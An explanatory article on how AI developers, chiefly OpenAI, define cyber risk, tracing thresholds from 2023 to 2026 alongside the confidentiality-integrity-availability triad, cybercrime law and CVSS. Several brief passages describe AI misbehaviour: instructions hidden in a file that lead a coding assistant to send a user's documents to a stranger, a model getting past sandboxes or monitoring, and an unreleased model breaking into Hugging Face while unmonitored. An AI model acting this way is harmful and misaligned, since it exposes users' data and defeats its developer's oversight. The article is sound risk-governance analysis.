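# How frontier AI risk frameworks define cyber risk

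## What a cyber risk category is

A cyber risk category is the part of an AI developer's safety policy that deals with attacks on computer systems. Companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models publish these policies to name the severe dangers they test for and say what they will do if a model poses one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) lists cyberattack first and defines the category as risks from "use of the model for cyber-exploitation" that disrupts the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems.

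"Use of the model" means that the model is the instrument of the attack. Usually, a malicious person uses it to help attack another computer system. The phrase does not specify how much of the work the model does. It also does not specify a user, so it does not clearly exclude an attack that a model carries out without being asked.

"Cyber-exploitation" means taking advantage of a weakness in a system. OpenAI did not define the term, but a comment on its lowest risk level narrows the meaning. OpenAI did not count finding flaws at that level, because it thought the harm came from building an attack on a flaw and launching it at a target. It put its tests of deception and social engineering (talking someone into giving up access or information) under a separate category, persuasion.

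The last part of the sentence describes the harm, which is damage to any one of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means protecting information and systems from unauthorised disclosure, integrity means protecting them from unauthorised change, and availability from loss of timely access. The sentence sets no minimum amount of damage, but OpenAI limited the whole framework to catastrophic risk, meaning hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, or severe harm or death for many people. Using a model to deface a village website would therefore meet the definition but fall far below the framework's threshold.

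### A simple intrusion and its vocabulary

OpenAI used a lot of security jargon in 2023 without explaining it. The following hypothetical example illustrates what the terms mean. An attacker wants the payroll records of a company that runs a web server anyone on the internet can reach.

The program on that server contains a mistake that makes it respond to a certain unusual input in a way its developers never intended. This flaw is called a vulnerability. It does no harm until an attacker uses an exploit, which is code or a procedure that turns the flaw into an effect the attacker wants, in this case control of the server. A demonstration that an exploit works is called a proof of concept. If the people who could fix the flaw don't know about it, there is no fix, and security specialists call both the flaw and its exploit a zero-day. If they published a fix last year but the company forgot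 to install it, an old exploit will work. OpenAI observed that weaker exploits are cheap and easy to buy, while exploits for well-defended platforms are scarce. It gave the example of a "zero-click" exploit for the iPhone, which needs no action from the phone's owner.

OpenAI's figures for a recent model illustrate the difference between these terms. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (Mehraj, November 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Of these vulnerabilities, 588 were previously unknown and the other 360 were already on record. OpenAI also claimed 81 unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, but this is a count of flaws, not working exploits. The company has also sent 304 critical Linux findings to the maintainers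 with proposed patches, and a flaw stops being a zero-day once the people who can fix it know about it.

The web server in the example holds no payroll records, so the attacker uses it as a foothold, finds a password or a trusted connection there, and moves on to a second machine and a third. This is called lateral movement. Meanwhile, the attacker controls the compromised machines through a hidden channel, known as command and control, and has to recognise valuable files, avoid detection and respond when defenders block access. OpenAI's 2023 list of key tasks in a cyber operation includes much the same steps and adds "black-box exploitation", which is attacking a system without any view of its inner workings. Finally, the attacker copies the records, changes the bank details in them, or locks them so that the company cannot pay its staff. An end-to-end operation is an attack that a model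 carries out from first access to this final effect.

The company could have made all this harder by installing fixes promptly, dividing its network into compartments and monitoring the traffic between them. A hardened target is a system with much stronger defences than usual. The upper levels of OpenAI's scale depend heavily on this term. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its thresholds refers to "reasonably hardened" targets at one level and "hardened" ones at the next, but it gives no way to measure either, so whoever builds a test has to decide which systems qualify.

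### How a framework works

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the earliest frontier AI risk framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, the testing organisation ARC Evals (now METR) helped write it and published an outline of the general design days later; OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December, has a similar structure. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a March 2026 commentary, Williams and Freund counted eleven more companies with such frameworks and traced legislation in California, New York and the European Union to these frameworks. OpenAI now has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, while the Preparedness Framework remains its own policy.

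Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI considers five questions before it tracks a capability as a risk category. It asks whether there is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm, whether tests can measure the capability, and whether the harm would be severe enough. It also asks whether the outcome would be new, meaning out of reach with the tools of about 2021, and whether the damage would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

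Each category then needs a threat model, an account of how the harm would come about. The threat model for cyberattack is roughly that few people have the skill to carry out an attack, which people mostly learn from experience, and this scarcity limits the number of attacks. An AI model that does the skilled work removes that limit, so familiar attacks become more common and the balance between attackers and defenders may shift.

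A capability threshold marks the point at which that account becomes realistic. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each category, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a kind of threat without ready precedent, for instance by finding and exploiting zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. Both thresholds describe what a model can do, whether or not anyone has used it that way or wants to.

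OpenAI describes its thresholds in words, so it tests for them indirectly. Automated evaluations, each with a cutoff score set in advance, give a first indication. Experts who play the attacker, or outside evaluators, may then look more closely. Testers use a version of the model that seldom refuses, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals, and they give it the best supporting software available. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do. Test scores alone don't settle whether a model has reached a threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

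The required safeguards follow from the level. For a model at High in cybersecurity, OpenAI calls for:

- security controls against theft of the model;
- safeguards against misuse before outside release;
- safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developer's intentions, before large-scale use inside the company.

At Critical the duties start earlier, during development, and OpenAI undertook to halt further development until it had specified what adequate protection would be.

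In 2026 OpenAI released a model, Astra, that had reached the highest threshold, Critical, but it added safeguards and planned to limit access to some features. In August the company announced that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. It slowed work on the model until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, after further evaluation. Two days later the company released the model broadly, with protections against harmful cyber actions that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger. Only a small group of testers was to get the most advanced cyber features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

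In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, and that OpenAI admitted it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

### Why developers divide risk into categories

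In 2023, OpenAI gave three reasons for asking several narrower questions about a new model instead of only asking whether it is dangerous.

One reason to treat cyber risk as its own category is that testers who want to see the worst case must prepare a model separately for each field. A general-purpose model may look unremarkable at hacking until someone fine-tunes it (trains it further on specialised material) or writes prompts suited to the job. Abilities also grow at different speeds, so OpenAI made its commitments depend on a rise in any single category, and being weak at biology does not offset being good at breaking into networks.

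Risk categories are also kept separate because people who can judge an exploit can seldom judge a laboratory protocol. Separate categories let each group of experts design its own tests and monitoring. OpenAI also wanted remedies narrow enough to leave other users unaffected. For example, Mehraj reported that the company later offered GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers doing authorised security work, a smaller intervention than withdrawing a general model from all its users.

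OpenAI conceded that its categories interact, and that convenience and the wish for a short list had influenced the grouping. Its 2023 document listed several sample tests under cybersecurity: multiple-choice questions on attack theory, a comparison of how many bugs professionals find in misconfigured web servers with and without the model's help, a test of understanding deliberately obscured code, and a capture-the-flag contest, in which players obtain a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable machine. Under persuasion, it listed a test of whether the model could write an email that got employees to enter their passwords on a fake site. A single attack that began with such an email and continued with an exploit would fall under both categories.

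### Attacks with a model, on a model and around it

People use the phrase "AI and cybersecurity" for at least three subjects. The first is attacks carried out with a model, like the payroll theft above with a model doing part of the work. The second is attacks on a model. A thief may copy its weights, the numbers produced in training that make up the model, or an outsider may plant instructions in a web page or document for the model to read and obey. The third is the security of the developer's own networks, staff accounts and data centres. Companies often discuss all three together. In a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI described tests of GPT-4 for cyber risk, a $1 million grant programme for AI-powered cybersecurity, and rewards for people who report flaws in its systems.

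The cyber category covers attacks made with a model. Security terms are not a reliable way to identify passages about it. OpenAI's governance framework uses the terms confidentiality, integrity and availability in its section on protecting the company's own critical assets, but not in its definition of "cyber offense", which concerns enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks.

Theft of weights still matters to the cyber category, because a thief can run the stolen model outside the developer's monitoring and try to strip out its refusals. In 2023 OpenAI promised stronger security, under the heading "asset protection", once a model reached High in any category, so a model dangerous only in biology would also require it. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lists specific practices, including multi-factor authentication, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure,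 staff on call around the clock and independent audits.

Planted instructions have no separate category. OpenAI's closest reference to them in 2025 was "subversion by an adversary", which it listed among the ways a model might come to cause severe harm on its own. For example, an outsider might hide instructions in a file that make a coding assistant send its user's private documents to a stranger. The outsider would have attacked the model and also used it to breach the confidentiality of someone's computer. On a plain reading, the 2023 definition covers that breach if the harm is large enough.

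The developer can also be a target. When OpenAI explained its Critical level in 2023, it named its own infrastructure as a possible target alongside military and industrial systems. In 2025 it added that a model able to act for long periods without direction might destroy OpenAI's ability to track all other risks if it could get past the company's sandboxes (closed test environments) or monitoring. The categories again overlap, since a 2023 sample test in which the model tries to break through the defences around its own weights is listed under model autonomy, although one route it mentions is finding a vulnerability in the software that runs the model.

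By August 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as evidence of growing risk. The company's new monitoring samples every token (the small units of text a model produces), aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and adds roughly 20% to computing costs. In this case, the developer's own security serves as a safeguard against attacks made with its model.

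The overlap can also be deliberate. In November 2026, OpenAI announced an exercise in which researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's defences. OpenAI's permission distinguishes this work from the first steps of an intrusion, but the 2023 definition does not mention permission.

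## Confidentiality, integrity and availability

OpenAI took the description of harm in its 2023 definition from computer security, where specialists have classified damage as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability for about fifty years. They often call these properties the CIA triad. Lawmakers have written it into criminal law, and engineers have based severity scores on it.

### The official definitions

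The US government's definitions appear in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote it so that federal agencies could rate how badly a breach would harm them. NIST took the definitions from section 3542 of title 44 of the US Code.

Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure", including ways of protecting personal privacy and proprietary information. It can be breached only if someone has restricted who may see the information, so the term doesn't apply to a published press release.

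Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". The statute also includes authenticity and non-repudiation under integrity. Authenticity means that information really comes from its apparent source, and non-repudiation means that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message. A forged payment order in a bank's system is therefore an integrity failure even if it overwrites nothing.

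Availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". Access must be timely, so an ambulance dispatcher whose map takes twenty minutes to load has lost availability even though every record is intact. One act can also harm two properties. Erasing the only copy of a file harms integrity, because it destroys information, and availability, because the owner can no longer use the file.

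Under a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code (2011), information security should prevent unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification and destruction. Some of this conduct fits awkwardly under any of confidentiality, integrity or availability, because an intruder can access or use a computer without disclosing or altering anything.

NIST separated the size of a harm from its kind. An agency rates each property low, moderate or high, depending on whether a loss would have a limited, serious, or "severe or catastrophic" effect on its operations, its assets or individuals. A payroll office might rate the confidentiality of its salary records moderate and their availability high. "Catastrophic" has a much lower bar here than in OpenAI's framework, because NIST meant a catastrophe for an organisation or individuals.

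### Where the three properties came from

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined the problem and listed an attacker's "classical objectives" as recovering information, manipulating it, and denying or degrading service. These correspond to losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, respectively. The word "classical" suggests that the list was already familiar.

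Anderson wrote that the listed objectives "do not really describe the basis for concern about computer security". He was worried about a hostile user who could write programs for a shared machine, because the operating systems of the time could not contain such a user.

He gave the example of an attack on a Honeywell computer whose operators had tried to limit what ordinary users could program. The attacker stored machine instructions in a list of numbers, got the computer to run them, and then asked the file system for a catalogue entry that did not exist. To check the name, the system copied part of its master catalogue, including users' passwords, into memory that belonged to the attacker's program. The system reported an error but did not erase the copy, so the attacker could print the passwords, leaving no trace of the theft, and log in as anyone.

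The passwords gave the attacker access to other people's files. Classifying the theft by its immediate effect, as information recovery, greatly understates that danger. Anderson's objection also applies to AI risk definitions, because a list of final effects does not show which abilities make them possible.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. They credited the division to security specialists such as Anderson. The categories were broad. Release could include "traffic analysis", in which an intruder infers content from only the pattern of someone's activity. Denial of use included crashing a system and firing a bullet into a computer.

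Saltzer and Schroeder also defined an unauthorised act as one that goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information, whether or not it also breaks a rule that the computer enforces. They added that the "intruder" may be a legitimate user of the same system, which they called the biggest complication for a shared computer that people use remotely.

The terms took longer to settle. The *Executive Guide to Computer Security* (1974), published by NIST under its former name, the National Bureau of Standards, treated data as having integrity only if nobody had altered, disclosed or destroyed it. A leak therefore counted as a loss of integrity, whereas today it would count as a loss of confidentiality.

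### The three properties in criminal law

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention, obliges the countries that join it to make certain acts crimes. It groups five offences under the heading of confidentiality, integrity and availability:

- Illegal access (Article 2) is entering all or part of a computer system without right.
- Illegal interception (Article 3) is using technical means to capture non-public transmissions of data.
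- Data interference (Article 4) is damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing data.
- System interference (Article 5) is seriously hindering a system's operation by tampering with data or sending it more.
- Misuse of devices (Article 6) is making, selling or obtaining attack tools or passwords for use in any of the other four offences.

Interception mainly harms confidentiality, data interference mainly harms integrity, and system interference mainly harms availability. Illegal access doesn't match any single property. The offence can be complete as soon as the intruder gets in, although a country may add conditions, such as that the intruder got past security measures or meant to obtain data. A person can commit misuse of devices before anyone has attacked a system. Article 6 exempts tools that people make or hold for authorised testing.

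The treaty puts computer-related forgery (Article 7) and computer-related fraud (Article 8) under a separate title. Forgery means creating false data so that others will treat it as genuine for legal purposes. Fraud means causing someone to lose property by manipulating data or interfering with a computer system for dishonest gain. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) quotes the committee that launched the project, which distinguished offences against the three properties from traditional offences committed through networks.

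One act can belong to both categories. A thief who changes the bank details in a payroll file to redirect wages to his own account commits both data interference, which harms the company's records, and fraud, which causes the financial loss. A risk framework limited to confidentiality, integrity and availability would still cover this theft, because changing the file breaches its integrity.

The treaty also contains conditions that the three properties lack. For all of these offences, the person must have acted intentionally and without right. Hindering a system is an offence only if the hindrance is serious, and a country may limit data interference to cases of serious harm. The countries that have joined the treaty explain in Council of Europe guidance notes that its wording is technology-neutral so that it covers future technologies. Someone who breaks into a server with an AI model's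 help has therefore committed illegal access, just as if he had done it by hand.

### The three properties in a severity score

Security teams often need to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10 that an industry body called FIRST maintains. In version 3.1, from 2019, an assessor rates the effect of a flaw on confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). No effect is worth 0, a low effect 0.22 and a high effect 0.56. The impact part of the score starts from this formula:

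impact = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

If a flaw lets an attacker read everything on a server but change nothing, C is 0.56 and the other two values are 0, so the impact is 1 − (0.44 × 1 × 1), or 0.56. If another flaw gives an attacker full control of the server, all three values are 0.56, and the impact is 1 − (0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44), or about 0.915. The impact of losing all three properties is therefore about 1.6 times that of losing one. The first loss adds 0.56, the second about 0.25 and the third about 0.11.

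CVSS then combines the impact with how easy the flaw is to exploit. If anyone on the internet can use the flaw without a password or help from the victim, and the damage stays within the flawed system, the leak scores 7.5 and the full takeover scores 9.8.

The formula gives the three properties equal weight. A flaw that exposes every patient record in a hospital has the same impact value, 0.56, as one that only shuts down the record system. The hospital can adjust the weights for its own use, but this does not change the base score that others see.

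FIRST released version 4 in 2023. Assessors now rate the three properties twice, once for the system that contains the flaw and once for any other systems the attack affects. FIRST also dropped the formula. It sorted the possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups and asked experts to compare the severity of the groups. A calculator now looks up the group's score and adjusts it for differences within the group. Users can also record that an attack could injure people.

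Neither version of CVSS measures harm to society. FIRST tells users that CVSS measures a flaw's severity and that they should not treat the base score as a measure of risk. The base score leaves out how many machines run the software and what people use them for, so a flaw in a program with fifty users can score 9.8. A developer that reports that its model found a hundred such flaws has given some evidence of the model's skill, but hasn't shown that the model could cause the catastrophic harm described in the developer's framework.

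### One ransomware attack

Ransomware is software that makes a victim's files unusable until the victim pays. Many criminals now steal the files first. The table below applies the three properties to a hypothetical attack of this kind on the payroll company from the earlier example.

| What the attacker does | Property harmed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits the web server and plants a hidden program | Integrity | The server runs code that its owner did not approve |
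| Copies the payroll records | Confidentiality | An outsider can read them, although the company still has its own copy |
| Deletes the backups | Integrity and availability | The attacker destroys data that the company needs for recovery |
| Encrypts the payroll files | Integrity and availability | The files have changed, and staff cannot use them |
| Threatens to publish the records | None beyond the earlier theft | The threat is extortion, and publication would spread the disclosure further |

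Each kind of damage needs a different remedy. If the company kept one backup offline, it can restore the files and pay its staff within days. It must also find the hidden program, or the attacker may return. A backup cannot undo the theft, because the attacker still has a copy of the records. Criminals combine the two methods because a company that can restore its files may still pay to prevent publication. The company gets only a promise that the criminals will delete their copies, and it cannot check whether they do.

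The table would look almost the same for an attack on a hospital, with patient records in place of payroll records. The payroll company's staff might be paid a week late, while the hospital's patients might die because doctors could not see their test results.

### Hard cases

The ransomware attack is easy to classify because the attacker breaks into a computer and damages it in familiar ways, but other harmful uses of computers are harder to classify.

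Suppose a criminal uses an AI-generated copy of a finance director's voice to persuade a clerk to transfer money. The company loses money, but its systems keep all three properties, because the clerk has permission to make payments, the bank's software works correctly, and the records accurately show what she did. The case for calling this an integrity failure is weak, even though NIST's definition of integrity includes authenticity. It is stronger if the criminal forges the director's email address, since a message with a false source is then stored in the company's own system. If every lie that reached someone through a computer counted as an integrity failure, the cyber category would include most modern fraud. Some developers do want fraud included, and Meta has explicitly listed it. If the caller instead asks for the clerk's password and logs in with it, the scam becomes the first step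 of an intrusion.

An intruder who logs in with a stolen password has not necessarily exploited a flaw in the software, which admits anyone who supplies the right password. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's account of authorisation, reading the records still breaches confidentiality, because their owner did not want this person to read them. Anderson warned in 1972 that an impostor with a long-lasting password could read another user's files from a different terminal for a long time, with little chance of discovery. The harm fits OpenAI's definition, but it is unclear whether "cyber-exploitation" includes logging in normally with someone else's password.

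An employee with her own valid password can cause the same harm. If a payroll officer sells salary records that she is allowed to read for her work, she breaches confidentiality by breaking a restriction on disclosure. Better software security would not necessarily have prevented this. *Computers at Risk* (National Research Council, 1991) points out that technical measures cannot stop people from doing what their jobs entitle them to do.

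Mass scraping is the automated copying of large amounts of data from websites. If the data is public and nobody has restricted its use, copying it does not breach confidentiality under NIST's definition. It may still be harmful, because a stalker who combines a person's posts, photographs and property records may work out where that person lives and when they are away. Saltzer and Schroeder defined privacy as a person's ability to decide who receives information about them, and treated it as a separate subject from security. The case is harder if a website's terms forbid scraping. By Saltzer and Schroeder's test, the copying then goes against the wishes of whoever controls the information, even though anyone with a browser can read it. NIST's definition does not settle whether a ban in the terms counts as an "authorized restriction". A scraper that sends so many requests that the site stops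 working harms availability, whether or not the copying breaches confidentiality.

An influence campaign usually leaves all three properties intact. Its organisers might use a model to write thousands of posts for invented people and publish them through ordinary accounts. The platform stores and displays the posts as submitted. When people say that such campaigns threaten the integrity of an election, they mean its fairness, not the integrity of data. If the organisers hijack a journalist's account or change the vote totals on an official website, they have also attacked a computer system. OpenAI's 2023 decision to give persuasion its own category fits this distinction.

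Physical damage can be the result of an attack on a computer or the means of one. If an attacker changes the settings of a controller at a water plant so that a pump runs too fast and breaks, the changed settings are a loss of integrity. The broken pump, and any illness in the town, are consequences that the three properties do not describe. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) warned that computers inside medical and transport equipment were creating new vulnerabilities. If a person instead smashes the controller with a hammer, this is a denial of use by Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning about the bullet, so it harms availability. OpenAI's definition excludes this attack only because it requires "cyber-exploitation".

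### Parker's six properties

The best-known alternative to the triad comes from Donn Parker, a computer crime researcher. In his 1998 book *Fighting Computer Crime*, he kept the three properties and added possession (or control), authenticity and utility.

Parker argued that people can lose each of the additions separately. A thief who takes an encrypted backup tape but cannot decrypt it has deprived the owner of control over the data without disclosing it. A letter with a false signature lacks authenticity even if nobody has altered it since it was written. A company that encrypts its only copy of a file and then loses the key still has the file but cannot use it, so the file has lost its utility.

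Defenders of the triad can answer two of these examples with NIST's definitions. Integrity there includes authenticity, and availability covers the "use" of information as well as access to it, so the file without a key is unavailable. Parker can reply that such broad definitions blur differences that matter in practice, because a company that checks files for changes may not notice that one was false from the start. That is a good reason for a security team to keep a longer checklist, but a weaker reason to change a risk definition, since the three properties, read broadly, cover the same losses.

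Possession, or control, is harder to fit under confidentiality, integrity or availability. An intruder might use stolen passwords to enter a power company's control network, make sure he can return, and then do nothing for a year. He may have read very little and changed nothing, and the electricity supply continues. Yet he can now cause a blackout whenever he chooses, and the company no longer has sole control of its network. He has already committed illegal access under the Budapest Convention. OpenAI's 2023 wording refers to disrupting one of the three properties, so it is unclear whether it covers him before he reads something sensitive or acts. A framework that added control to its list would clearly cover him.

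Adding authenticity as a separate property could make the cyber category too broad. The finance director's cloned voice and the invented people in the influence campaign are both inauthentic, so a broad reading would include them and make the category overlap with fraud and persuasion. The experts who test whether a model can break into a network would then also have to judge whether it can deceive people convincingly. A developer that wants to cover intruders who have not yet acted can mention unauthorised access or control directly, as the U.S. Code and the Budapest Convention do, without adopting all six properties.

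### What the three properties contribute to a risk definition

In a risk definition, the three properties mainly serve to name the kind of harm. A developer can use them to group data theft, sabotage and shutdowns in one category, and to justify treating most scams and propaganda elsewhere. Evaluators can also apply them without knowing the attacker's motive. In a test on a simulated network, they can check whether the model read a protected file, changed a record or stopped a service.

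Confidentiality, integrity and availability don't measure the scale of an attack. A teenager who locks one family's photographs and a state that locks the computer systems of every hospital in a country have both attacked availability. A framework therefore has to address scale elsewhere, as OpenAI's does.

The properties also don't cover who or what caused the harm. A hospital's computers may freeze because of a criminal, a faulty software update or a model that exceeded its instructions. The loss of availability is the same in each case, but a developer would need different safeguards against a malicious user and against its own model.

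Confidentiality, integrity and availability also don't measure how much a model contributed to an attack. Two thieves might steal the same payroll records, one after asking a model to explain an error message that he could have looked up in a manual, and the other after having it find the vulnerability, write the exploit and copy the files. The loss of confidentiality is the same in both cases, although the model contributed much more to the second theft.

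## How OpenAI has defined the category since 2023

OpenAI's definition of cyber risk included confidentiality, integrity and availability for only sixteen months. In April 2025 OpenAI redefined the category as something a model can do, and in May 2026 it added a second definition, for legal purposes, that refers to large-scale attacks. It also rewrote the levels at which it must act. The wording had little practical effect at first because OpenAI judged that none of its models was capable enough to reach the upper levels, but several models reached them in 2026.

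### December 2023: a harm with four levels

OpenAI defined the category by harm to computer systems and the levels within it by what a model could do. A model rated Low helped attackers mainly with work other than programming, such as translation or finding the useful parts of confidential documents. A model rated Medium made skilled attackers considerably faster at key tasks, and OpenAI suggested a twofold time saving as the cutoff.

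A model would reach High if it could find weaknesses in hardened targets and develop proofs of concept for valuable exploits without human intervention. It would also reach High if it could carry out a whole operation of this kind by itself after a person gave it a detailed strategy.

There were also two ways to reach Critical. A model qualified if it could find flaws and build working zero-day exploits, of every severity, "across all software projects" without human intervention. It also qualified if it could devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. For example, such a model could plan its own attack if told to shut down a particular power company, while a High model would need the user to plan it.

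OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the document but thought the Critical thresholds were too high, given the potential harm if OpenAI got them wrong. The words "all software projects" support this complaint. Taken literally, they mean that a model able to break into every bank and hospital would not qualify under this criterion if it failed to break one obscure accounting program. Nobody could run the test either, because nobody can list all software projects or attack every one.

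OpenAI planned to score each model twice, without safeguards and with them. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was Medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that score was High or lower. A model that scored Critical without safeguards could therefore stay in development if the safeguards lowered its score to High. OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that such a model would not begin Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

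### April 2025: an ability with two levels

In the second version of the framework, OpenAI described the category as a model's ability to help develop tools and execute operations "for cyberdefense and cyberoffense". OpenAI included defence because the same skills are used for both, but the category's two thresholds concern attack.

The new definition has no list of harms, which changes how some hard cases are classified. A model that got an intruder into a power company's control network and kept him hidden there has clearly helped to execute an offensive operation, even if he has not yet disrupted anything. The drawback is that OpenAI did not define "cyberoffense". The three properties at least gave evaluators a way to distinguish attacking a computer from using one to deceive people, and OpenAI did not replace them.

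In 2023, OpenAI's framework covered scams under persuasion. OpenAI has since removed persuasion because it judged that those risks did not fit its criteria, and said it would address them through product rules and investigations of misuse. Social engineering now appears only within "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. This includes deceiving people where the attack requires it. OpenAI studies this capability but has set no threshold for it. The framework therefore still has a place for a model that tricks a clerk into revealing her password in order to enter a network, but no obvious place for one that only tricks her into paying a false invoice.

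OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels, explaining that it had not used them in running the framework. Medium had been the highest score allowed for release, but that limit applied to scores measured with safeguards in place, and OpenAI dropped those scores too. It now thought that repeating the capability tests on the protected model was a flawed way to judge safeguards. Instead, it rates what the model can do and assesses each safeguard separately.

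Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI had to stop developing a model that was still rated "Critical" with its safeguards in place. Since 2025, the rating has described the model's ability rather than the danger that remains after safeguards, and OpenAI may sell a Critical model if it judges that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

OpenAI broadened the High threshold in 2025. The 2023 threshold required valuable exploits against hardened targets. Under the 2025 threshold, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, and the targets need only be "reasonably hardened". A model that could run a thousand competent attacks on ordinary businesses might now be High, even if none of those attacks would get into a well-defended bank. OpenAI lists kinds of automation only as examples, so a model that removed a bottleneck in some other way could also qualify.

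The 2025 threshold is stricter in one respect, since it refers to exploitation itself, while a proof of concept was enough in 2023. OpenAI also stopped mentioning models that need a person to give them a detailed strategy, so it is unclear whether such a model would count as automating an operation "end-to-end".

For the Critical threshold, OpenAI replaced "all software projects" with "many hardened real-world critical systems". This made the threshold easier to reach and easier to test, because an evaluator can choose, for example, a browser, an operating system and an industrial controller, and test the model on each. But the systems now have to be hardened and critical, so breaking thousands of badly written phone apps does not count toward the threshold. OpenAI did not say how many systems count as "many". It did not change the alternative condition, a novel attack planned and executed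 from a general goal.

OpenAI only partly updated its explanation of the Critical level. The explanation still refers to exploits "for all software", though it now says these "could" lead to catastrophe, where the 2023 version said they "would". OpenAI therefore justifies the new threshold by describing the danger of a model more capable than the threshold requires, which doesn't help evaluators decide how many systems are enough to meet it.

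The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

### May 2026: a legal category with three tiers

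OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists "cyber offense" as a systemic risk, the document's term for the severe risks that the law requires OpenAI to manage. The category covers the risk of enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", for instance by making it much easier for malicious people to get started or by greatly increasing the damage they can do.

OpenAI had returned to defining a risk, but not to the three properties. It also wrote scale into the definition, whereas in 2023 it had relied on a separate limit to catastrophic harm. Defacing a village website would meet the 2023 definition but not this one. A strict reader could take the word "sophisticated" to exclude a case where a model lets ten thousand amateurs each run a crude ransomware attack. OpenAI probably means to include such a case, since it refers to lower barriers to entry.

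OpenAI brought persuasion back in this document under the name "harmful manipulation". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion, so it is still unclear where the false invoice belongs.

The cyber category has three tiers, and OpenAI built the upper two from the 2025 levels. The table below matches all three tiers with the earlier levels, though Tier 1 corresponds only approximately to the two lowest levels of 2023.

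| December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low: useful to attackers mainly for work other than programming | No level | Tier 1: help equivalent to public resources |
| Medium: makes skilled attackers much faster at key tasks | No level | Tier 1: material help to active operations that use known methods |
| High: proofs of concept for valuable exploits against hardened targets, or whole operations from a detailed strategy | High: removes bottlenecks, for instance by automating operations against reasonably hardened targets | Tier 2: as High in 2025, with substantial uplift to small organisations |
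| Critical: zero-day exploits across all software projects, or novel attacks from a general goal | Critical: zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems, or novel attacks from a general goal | Tier 3: as Critical in 2025 |

The reference to small organisations in Tier 2 is new. OpenAI's High threshold doesn't specify an attacker, so a model that removed bottlenecks only for a large intelligence agency could meet it without clearly belonging to Tier 2. OpenAI's examples for Tier 2 are also more demanding than the High threshold, and include finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in technically novel ways and running long campaigns that avoid detection.

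OpenAI attaches no fixed duties to the tiers. It considers the risk that remains after safeguards and does not deploy a model if that risk is unacceptable. The governance framework has no equivalent of the 2025 promise to halt development at Critical, and it mainly covers models that OpenAI has deployed outside the company.

### The models OpenAI rated High and Critical

In December 2025, OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach a High cybersecurity rating and noted that recent ones could work by themselves for longer, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the first model with that rating, the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* (2026).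 OpenAI also began a trial of trusted access and committed $10 million in credits to help defenders adopt AI.

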